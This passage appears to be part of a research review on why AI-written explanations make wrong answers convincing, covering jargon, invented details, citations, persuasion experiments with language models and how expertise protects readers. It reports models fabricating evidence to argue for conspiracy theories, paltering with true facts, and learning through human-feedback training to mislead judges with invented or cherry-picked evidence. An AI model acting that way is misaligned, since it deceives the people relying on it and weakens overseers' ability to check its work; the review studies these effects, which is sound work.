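| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

Claude's text scored 4.7 grades higher than the human persuaders' text. Its sentences were 5.5 words longer on average, which accounts for 2.2 of those grades under the formula (0.39 × 5.5), and its longer words account for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that this more sophisticated style may signal expertise. But most adults can easily read text at an eighth-grade level, and Claude's text was hard only compared with that of the human persuaders, who scored so low because they typed fragments of about five words.

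Claude's chats were also five times as long, so the difference in success cannot be attributed to reading difficulty. Liu and colleagues tested whether features such as word count, emotional tone and hedges could explain Claude's advantage, but they did not test reading difficulty. When they analysed the features together, only extreme words such as "absolutely" and "completely" had a significant indirect effect, which accounted for less than a fifth of the advantage. DeepSeek's text was also much more complex than the human persuaders', but its overall lead over them was not statistically significant (62.6% against 59.3%, p = 0.07), although its lead was significant when it argued for wrong answers.

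GPT-3's false explanations showed weak signs of the opposite, as texts that scored as easier to read were slightly more effective against true headlines. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied reading difficulty, and writing styles differ in too many other ways for correlations to show whether reading difficulty was the cause.

One experiment varied specialist vocabulary in persuasive texts, but it varied other features at the same time. In *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, De Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) asked 236 online workers about myths such as the idea that platforms pay everyone equally for the same work. They then showed those who believed a myth a counterargument written by an expert or a language model. Some versions contained specialist terms, but they also differed in who wrote them, whether they addressed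 the worker's own reasons, and whether they cited sources. Agreement with the myths fell with every version. All the counterarguments defended the truth, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether jargon makes false claims more convincing.

### When difficulty helps a false explanation

A technical term is most likely to make a false explanation convincing when it seems to name a missing cause whose absence readers would otherwise notice. The effect is stronger if the surrounding sentence is simple. Readers also have to believe the term is real and relevant, and not stop to put the explanation in their own words. Long words that name nothing new, such as Oppenheimer's thesaurus substitutions, don't seem to supply a missing cause, and they make the writer look worse.

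If this is right, jargon should increase belief in logically invalid explanations more than in valid ones with a false premise. If the Empire State Building had only 44 elevators, it would follow that it doesn't have more than 70, so a technical term would only clutter that explanation. But the use of freeze-drying in vaccine production doesn't make it the leading cause of the climate crisis, and calling the process "lyophilization" might hide that gap. Jargon would then make it harder for readers who don't know the subject to check an explanation's logic, which is one of the few things they can check.

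This is still an inference. Participants in the neuroscience and jargon experiments read explanations of why something happens, which presupposed that it does. For instance, Cruz and Lombrozo's participants read explanations of why scented candles cause bladder cancer, not arguments about whether they do. A direct test would present arguments for the same false answer, with and without a gap in the reasoning, in both plain and technical words, and measure whether people believe the answer.

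Jargon can backfire when people have reasons to resist the message. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019) reports an experiment in which 650 people read about new technologies. Jargon made the information harder to process, which made readers more resistant to persuasion, made the technologies seem riskier and reduced support for adopting them. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* also reports an experiment with 650 people, in which jargon disrupted reading even when the text defined the terms. A false explanation would therefore probably be more likely to convince a wary reader if it used plain words.

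## Invented details, figures and references

A name, a number or a place can make a false explanation look better informed, as a technical term can. In one false headline that Danry and colleagues used, Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organization, had announced "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. GPT-3 supported this by writing that the organization would launch a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. The explanation reads like a news report, even though none of it is about Abort-a-Palooza.

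GPT-3's honest explanation of the same headline gave its reason in 12 words, compared with 27 for the deceptive one. The reason was only that the organization had not mentioned such an event, with no campaign or city named. Someone defending a false claim can invent as many details as they like, but a truthful denial often has little to describe because nothing happened.

### Why extra detail should lower belief

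Each added detail is one more thing that can be false. According to the conjunction rule of probability, two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Planned Parenthood announced a bus tour. If it did, the reader puts the chance that the campaign had the name GPT-3 gave it at 50%, and if the name is also right, the chance that the tour would stop in Raleigh at 20%. The chance that the whole story is true is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. The vaguer claim that Planned Parenthood announced a bus tour is ten times as likely.

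The rule limits how confident readers should be in the story, but it does not directly limit how confident they should be in the verdict that the story supports. The headline could still be true if the tour skipped Raleigh. Readers can reasonably become more confident in a verdict after a detailed explanation, as long as the details are evidence for it.

### Why it often raises belief

People often judge the more detailed of two stories to be the more likely one, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken and cared deeply about social justice as a student. In one group of students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky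 and Kahneman attributed this to people judging probability by how well a description fits, and the feminist movement fits Linda better than banking does.

Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That misreading can't happen when each person sees only one version, as in another of the tests. Some professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The typical estimate for the longer version was about three times as high. Readers of an AI explanation also usually see only one version, so they have no shorter one to compare it with.

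Details can also make the person giving them seem more reliable. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989), Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus had mock jurors read about a trial in which witnesses did or didn't mention trivial details, such as what a customer had bought. These details could affect judgments of guilt even when they had nothing to do with the culprit. The jurors seemed to infer that a witness who remembered small things had paid close attention and would remember a face. But in an earlier experiment by Gary Wells and Michael Leippe, people who had seen a staged theft and remembered more about the room tended to be worse at identifying the thief.

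Trusting detail can be reasonable when a person tells the story. Suppose a reader gives a story a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that people name a city in 60% of true stories and 20% of invented ones, perhaps because those who invent stories fear that someone will check. A named city then triples the odds to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. A language model can name a city as easily in a false story as in a true one. If it does so 60% of the time in both cases, the city is no evidence, and the chance stays at 20%.

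### More claims, more persuasion

The largest experiments on factual detail in AI persuasion concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

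The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim from more than 91,000 conversations, for a total of 466,769 claims. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, about 0.30 points per additional claim (95% confidence interval, 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion among all the experimental conditions. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also change the tone or the choice of arguments, so adding a claim alone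 may not raise persuasion by 0.30 points.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims met that threshold. The share was lower when the most persuasive models were instructed to provide facts and evidence.

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to provide facts |
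|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The number of inaccurate claims rose much faster than their share. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to provide facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. If 38% of 25 claims were inaccurate, a person would see nine or ten inaccurate claims in one conversation, compared with about two if 22% of 10 claims were inaccurate.

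These accuracy figures depend on an AI checker. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the same messages, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the checker's. That is good agreement, but the sample ran from messages with no claims to messages with ten, and all 198 came from an older version of GPT-4o, so it is weaker evidence about the checker's accuracy on GPT-4.5. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a checker that is consistently too strict or too lenient. GPT-4.5 scored at least 12 points higher in the third experiment than in the second under both kinds of instruction, so comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

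### Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

Inventing facts might make models more persuasive, or it might be a side effect of trying to supply so many facts. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary instruction to provide facts. Its effect was 0.73 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

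This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. With the total number of claims held constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments. False claims therefore seem to persuade about as well as true ones, with the advantage that a model can always invent more.

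Later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had similar results. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The models averaged about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers made a model write messages as short as a debater's, and as slowly, it averaged about 12 claims and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. It was then about as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against the AI.

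The limit also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the 4.2 points can't all be attributed to the number of claims. In a separate analysis, persuasion was more strongly related to the number of claims than to the number of words. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If inaccurate claims had no effect, leaving them out should not have made the prediction worse. But with only 13 groups, the gap is not firm evidence that inaccurate claims persuade.

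People barely noticed the inaccuracies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly related as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Most conspiracy theories are false statements about what happened, so they are closer than political opinions to the false answers that a deceptive explanation defends. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They then chatted with a model that argued either for or against it. An AI checker with web access classified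 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

One participant put the likelihood that the government sprays "chemtrails" from planes to control behavior at 49%. That estimate rose to 99% after GPT-4o supported the idea with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the false claims were rebutted.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version whose safeguards the researchers had trained away, and the second used the ordinary model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the ordinary model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of checkable supporting claims that the AI checker rated below 40 out of 100 for accuracy when the model argued for a theory.

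| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary (814) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary, accurate claims only (818) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When it was allowed to invent facts, the model argued about as effectively for the theories as against them. People rated its arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against, and said they got more new information from them. Made-up facts easily seem new because nobody has heard them before.

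The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half, but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. The researchers recruited separately for each experiment, so this comparison is not randomized, and the people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment, so they call its results exploratory. However, the drop is large, and a difference between samples would probably have changed the effect of arguing against the theories too.

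Two things happened under the accuracy instruction. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, the average effect must have been about 7.8 points, since

0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

The fall from 11.9 to 7.8 comes from weaker arguments, and the further fall to 4.6 comes from conversations in which the model did not make the case. Costello and colleagues attribute the total drop largely to those conversations, but by this rough calculation the conversations account for a little less than half of it.

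### Misleading with true claims

A rise of 7.8 points with mostly accurate claims is still substantial. A persuader can mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice called paltering, and checking each fact would not expose the error. For example, someone blaming the climate crisis on vaccine production could truthfully describe how much energy a vaccine factory uses and never mention power stations.

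The ordinary model's most accurate conversations were about as persuasive as the rest. In the top quarter for accuracy, belief in the theories rose by 11.5 points, compared with 11.9 overall. This seems to conflict with the large effect of the accuracy instruction. One possible reason is that the instruction asked for logical as well as factual accuracy, so it may have led the model to draw more careful conclusions from the facts. Another is that some theories have more true facts in their favor than others. A model could argue for one of those both accurately and persuasively, but if a theory had no such facts, the model would have to invent them or stop arguing for it.

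In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people chatted with one of four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories. Of the other three models, the one with the smallest share of false claims was the most persuasive. The models differ in too many ways for this to show that false claims make a text less persuasive, but it doesn't support the idea that inventing more of a text makes it more convincing.

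Correcting the invented evidence worked well. After the first experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI might have misled them, and had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The warning may have caused part of the drop, and few people who read a false explanation in ordinary life get either a warning or a rebuttal.

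### From opinions to factual answers

The results on political opinions may not carry over to explanations of factual answers. A debate about taxes or immigration has true facts on both sides, and each new one can reasonably shift an opinion a little. The answer to a factual question may depend on a single fact. In the elevator example, one invented number is enough to persuade, and 36 more claims about the building would add nothing. More claims are likely to make a false answer more convincing mainly when no single fact settles the question, as with the cause of the climate crisis.

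Most of the evidence also comes from conversations, in which a model can respond to each objection. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with a fixed 200-word message, which is closer to an ordinary explanation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o (a gap of 2.9 points) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.6 points), which implies that the fixed messages moved opinions by about 7 points.

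The conspiracy experiments are a better guide because they measured belief in factual claims, but they included only participants who were unsure of the theory at the start. Those participants' beliefs could shift a lot in either direction. A few invented details may not change the mind of someone who firmly believes that a plane's black box is orange.

Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that the effect would fade quickly if people were only counting claims as a peripheral cue. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, despite using many more claims. But the 0.4-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.9, so the two rates of fading are hard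 to compare.

### Citations that don't support the answer

A reference tells readers where they can check a claim, which can reassure them even if they never look. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether references have to be relevant to reassure readers. They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had no citations, one or five. The citations were bracketed numbers that displayed a web address when someone moved the mouse over them. For some people the addresses came from a web search on the answer, and for others from searches on other participants' questions.

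| Citations | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust almost as much as five did. In a regression that controlled for people's backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and replacing them with random ones lowered it by 0.27.

Ding and colleagues' figures don't establish the claim in their summary that citations raised trust even when they were random. Compared with no citations, random ones added 0.39 − 0.27, or about 0.13 points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.1 even if you treat all ten of a person's ratings as independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared random citations directly with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked. Average trust was 7.55 for those answers and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could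 also be due to chance.

People in the experiment seldom checked citations. They moved the mouse over one for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. They trusted the answers they checked less than the others, which may be because of what they saw or because they checked answers they already doubted. Finding a random address didn't noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

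### Broken links in AI search

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read the same nine answers, which came from the AI summaries above Google's search results and covered topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another without. People rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

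References raised the score by 0.09 points, a very small effect. The reported standard error is 0.02, but it doesn't account for each person rating nine answers, so the true uncertainty is larger. The result remained significant in a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffled which treatment people had received. References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI.

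For seven of the answers, people in the reference group randomly saw either the original links or a version with one broken, invalid or made-up link. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad link, which was not a significant difference. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken".

That wording suggests a more severe test than the one they ran. Only one link per answer was bad, so readers still had the others. The two remaining answers already had hallucinated references from Google, which the researchers left unchanged. The experiment shows that one bad link among several does little damage to trust, but not how people would react to an answer in which every reference is fake. It also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones.

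### When links protect readers

In the experiment with the fictional system Theta, by contrast, links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The results are compatible because a general rating of trust can rise while people accept fewer wrong answers, if links make them more confident in the right ones. Theta's links were also genuine, so a person who followed one from a wrong answer could discover the mistake.

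Whether links protect readers depends on how many people open them and on what they find. Let c be the share of readers who open a link. Suppose an unopened link raises acceptance of a wrong answer by g percentage points, and opening one lowers it by d points. The overall change is

(1 − c) × g − c × d

Suppose links raise acceptance of wrong answers by g percentage points among readers who don't open them and lower it by d points among readers who do. Links then protect readers on average if the share who open them, c, is greater than g ÷ (g + d). The results for Theta suggest that d could be as high as about 17. If d is 17 and g is 3, links do more good than harm once more than 15% of readers open them. Acceptance of wrong answers rises by 1 point if 10% of readers open them and falls by 5 points if 40% do.

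The value of g is a guess, and the results for Theta's unopened links suggest it could be zero. But a fabricated reference also changes d. If the page doesn't exist, a reader who clicks learns that the reference is bad but doesn't learn the right answer. If the page exists and is about the right subject, the reader has to read it closely to notice that it doesn't support the claim. In either case d is probably much smaller than 17, and links would protect readers only if a larger share of them clicked.

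Someone who wants to deceive readers therefore has a reason to cite real, relevant and long documents. None of these experiments tested such references.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, may also teach it to invent evidence without anyone asking it to deceive. A rater who can't check an answer may approve of a wrong one that looks well supported. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

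The models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, and people had a few minutes per task to judge whether the results were right. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs. On the passage questions, the trained models sometimes defended wrong answers with evidence they had picked selectively from the text or invented.

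The political experiments also used such training more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. Other models then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one. With open models from Meta, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and added about one claim to each, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers didn't instruct the predictor to favor falsehoods, but replies with more claims may have tended to be more persuasive and less accurate.

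When the researchers instead trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed.

The largest drop in accuracy came from OpenAI's own changes. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained the two versions for outsiders to say whether human approval caused the difference.

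GPT-5.2's behavior in the conspiracy experiment suggests that training can also discourage invention. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, although its instructions allowed it to make up evidence. But the experiment dealt with well-known kinds of misinformation, and GPT-5.2 may have recognized them. Costello and colleagues did not test whether it would be as careful when defending its own mistake about something obscure, such as the number of elevators in a building.

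## Which readers are swayed by which features

Someone who knows how many elevators the Empire State Building has will reject a wrong figure, however precise it looks. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts more broadly that readers with the knowledge and motivation to weigh an argument will also respond less than others to its length, tone and vocabulary.

Comparing groups of readers isn't enough to show which features sway them. If doctors accept fewer wrong medical answers than laypeople, that may be only because they know more of the right ones, and jargon might still sway them when they don't know the answer. Wood and colleagues varied the wording as well as comparing readers, but found only weak evidence that length matters more to less knowledgeable readers.

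### Reflection, trust and knowledge in the headline experiment

Danry and colleagues measured three things about their participants:

- Cognitive reflection is the habit of questioning the first answer that comes to mind. Participants answered three questions of the kind that asks what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more. (The tempting answer is 10 cents and the right one is 5.)
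- For trust in the AI, they answered six questions about its ability, benevolence and integrity.
- For knowledge, they rated how much they knew about the topic of each headline.

The table shows the summed regression coefficients for people who saw a wrong verdict. Each sum is how much higher or lower belief was, on the five-point scale, among people who scored one standard deviation higher on a given measure.

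| Measure | False headlines, verdict alone | False headlines, with explanation | True headlines, verdict alone | True headlines, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | −0.16 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Trust in the AI | +0.32 | +0.35 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Self-rated knowledge | −0.16 | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.21 |

More reflective readers were not significantly better protected against wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since the standard errors for false headlines are 0.07 and 0.09. It also measured reflection with three questions, which are a crude test of how carefully someone thinks.

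People who trusted the AI more were more likely to believe its wrong verdicts. For false headlines, this relationship was about as strong with an explanation as without one. Danry and colleagues report that trust did not significantly increase the additional effect of an explanation, which was about as large for distrustful people as for trusting ones. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have trusted the AI because it had convinced them.

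People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly less than others did when they saw deceptive explanations (−0.05), though the difference was smaller than with a bare wrong verdict (−0.16). They were also more likely to keep believing true headlines. Danry and colleagues report that self-rated knowledge went with more belief in false headlines when people saw deceptive explanations (0.18, p = 0.02), and suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible. But the 0.18 is an interaction term, which measures how the explanations changed the effect of knowledge, not the total effect. The pattern did not recur for trivia, where the same term was −0.16 and not significant.

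Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of expertise. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, which may have influenced the rating. Someone who had just read GPT-3's account of Planned Parenthood's bus tour might have felt better informed about the topic. If believing an explanation makes people feel knowledgeable, belief and self-rated knowledge will be correlated even if prior knowledge has no effect. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things, and those who overestimate most may be the easiest to persuade. Even people who know a topic well may not know the specific fact that shows whether a headline is true. Danry and colleagues recommend that future studies use an objective knowledge test.

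The reported results don't show whether any of the three traits changed how people responded to logical validity or length, so they don't directly test Petty and Cacioppo's prediction.

### Specialists and irrelevant neuroscience

The experiments on neuroscience explanations come closer to showing which readers are swayed by which features, because they varied a surface feature and included specialists. In the 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience didn't raise experts' ratings of bad explanations. According to Väth and colleagues, the experts found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

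In their own online study, Väth and colleagues sorted people into six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Their model implies that irrelevant neuroscience had these effects:

| Highest qualification | Effect on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|
| High school diploma | Doubled |
| Degree in natural sciences | Up 9% |
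| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field | Down about 40% |

The figures for single levels are approximate because they come from a model in which the effect changes evenly from one level to the next. But the overall trend is clear (p < 0.001).

But the specialists were not significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. Some experts rated a circular explanation 2 or 3. Resisting a surface feature and recognizing a bad argument may therefore be separate skills, but the study had only 84 people at the top two levels and could have missed an advantage.

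Other specialists did much better. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy for *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019). Väth and colleagues report that experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66.

Neuroscientists probably resist the brain-scan sentence because they know enough to see that it explains nothing, but they might be as impressed as anyone else by irrelevant chemistry.

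### Screening health innovations

Experts were no harder to influence in a field experiment reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 entries in a global health competition should advance to the next round. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or seeing both the recommendation and GPT-4's reasons for it.

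When GPT-4's recommendation rested on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. The reasons made no significant difference when the criteria were objective, meaning measurable facts. Both results were similar for experts and non-experts.

More compliance did not lead to better decisions. Lane and colleagues' later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. People who saw AI recommendations outperformed people working alone, but those who also saw reasons did no better than those who saw only recommendations. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a trade report on a newer version of the research, says that reasons led people to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

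This may contradict the idea that experts weigh arguments and ignore surface features less than it seems to, because the "experts" were people affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, financial sponsors or reviewers. They may have known the competition well but little about medicine. Even a medical expert would have had trouble proving GPT-4's subjective reasons wrong, because nobody can look up whether an idea is promising enough. On objective criteria, people could check the reasons against the application, and the reasons had no detectable effect.

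Mouse-tracking data offer some support for this account. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on objective criteria, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they saw its reasons. They may have found mistakes by checking, or they may have disagreed from the start and clicked to look for evidence.

In the later paper, people followed GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that people use coherence as a shortcut. But GPT-4 may have written more coherently about entries that were easy to judge, which could produce the same pattern even if coherence persuaded no one.

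### Doctors and cited sources

Wrong advice sways even doctors, who have relevant knowledge and a professional duty to get the answer right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors. It also cites Jabbour and colleagues, who found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

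Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at when doctors resist. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the option chosen by CORA, an AI system, and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's choice and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

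The table covers the cases in which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| Situation | Doctor judged a passage supportive | Doctor judged no passage supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When doctors thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they did so in only 2 of 25. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

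The passages may not have caused the doctors to switch. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the passages, and the doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who already had doubts might have read the same passage more generously. A direct test would pair the same wrong answer with passages that match only its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

Doctors had good reason to pay attention to the passages. Chanda and colleagues' figures for questions with three raters imply that most raters saw support for about 85% of CORA's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. The passages were also real, and a real passage about the right disease can look like evidence even if it doesn't settle the question.

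CORA gave no argument of its own, so the study is about citations rather than how an explanation is written. According to *AI Consilium*, the studies by Umerenkov and Jabbour concern the effect of having an explanation at all. None of these results shows whether a doctor would find the same wrong explanation more convincing if it were longer, more confident or more technical.

Training doctors to be wary of AI may not keep them from being misled by it. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's flawed suggestions made doctors less accurate even though they had received AI-literacy training.

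### Time pressure and incentives

Petty and Cacioppo's theory also predicts that hurried readers will rely more on surface features. Lane and Boussioux's 2025 working paper on the innovation experiment attributes people's reliance on GPT-4's reasons to "the high cognitive load of rapid innovation screening". But the experiment varied the help people received across its three conditions, not the time they had, so it can't show that haste was the cause.

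Making people think first seems to help. Danry and colleagues cite an experiment on healthy food choices in which researchers limited access to the AI's recommendations so people had to draw their own conclusions. This reduced over-reliance, but people found it more demanding. Careful use of AI can also take time that busy professionals may not have. In one randomized trial cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

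Paying people to check has its own difficulty. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that it gets more expensive as AI systems become more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A simple version of the problem shows why. Suppose an employer pays a bonus only for errors caught, and a check always finds an error if there is one. Checking is then worth the effort only if

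bonus × error rate ≥ cost of one check

If checking an answer takes effort that the employee values at $1, the bonus for finding a mistake has to be at least $10 when one answer in ten is wrong and at least $1,000 when one in a thousand is. Without such a bonus, even an expert who could find the mistake may not look for it.

Asking the AI to justify a doubtful answer may not help either. The D^3 Institute at Harvard cites research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model generated arguments for its answer.

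### Expertise or the ability to check

Readers don't always need expertise to benefit from an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These questions test reasoning about a short text, so readers can check an answer without outside knowledge.

| Shown to participants | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
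|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

In the LSAT study, the model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, although people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. In the innovation experiment, by contrast, reasons increased compliance without improving decisions. One likely cause of the difference is that LSAT readers could compare the explanation with the text in front of them, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

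These results suggest that expertise protects readers mainly when they can use it to check the content. Neuroscientists resisted irrelevant neuroscience, but MIT Solve's experts followed GPT-4's reasons as readily as non-experts did when the criteria were matters of judgment. Even doctors who could answer a question correctly sometimes abandoned the right answer when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

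An average over many questions can hide this limit. Suppose technical wording makes readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer they can't check, but has no effect when they can check the answer. If specialists can check 80% of the wrong answers they see, the average effect on them is only 2 points. Researchers might then conclude that specialists are immune, even though they would be as easily swayed as anyone else on the other 20%.

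Specialists may be able to check a smaller share of an AI's mistakes than of questions in general. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that doctors were right on their own 73% of the time when CORA was right, but only 52% when it was wrong. If doctors could check only that 52%, technical wording would have an average effect of almost 5 points on them.

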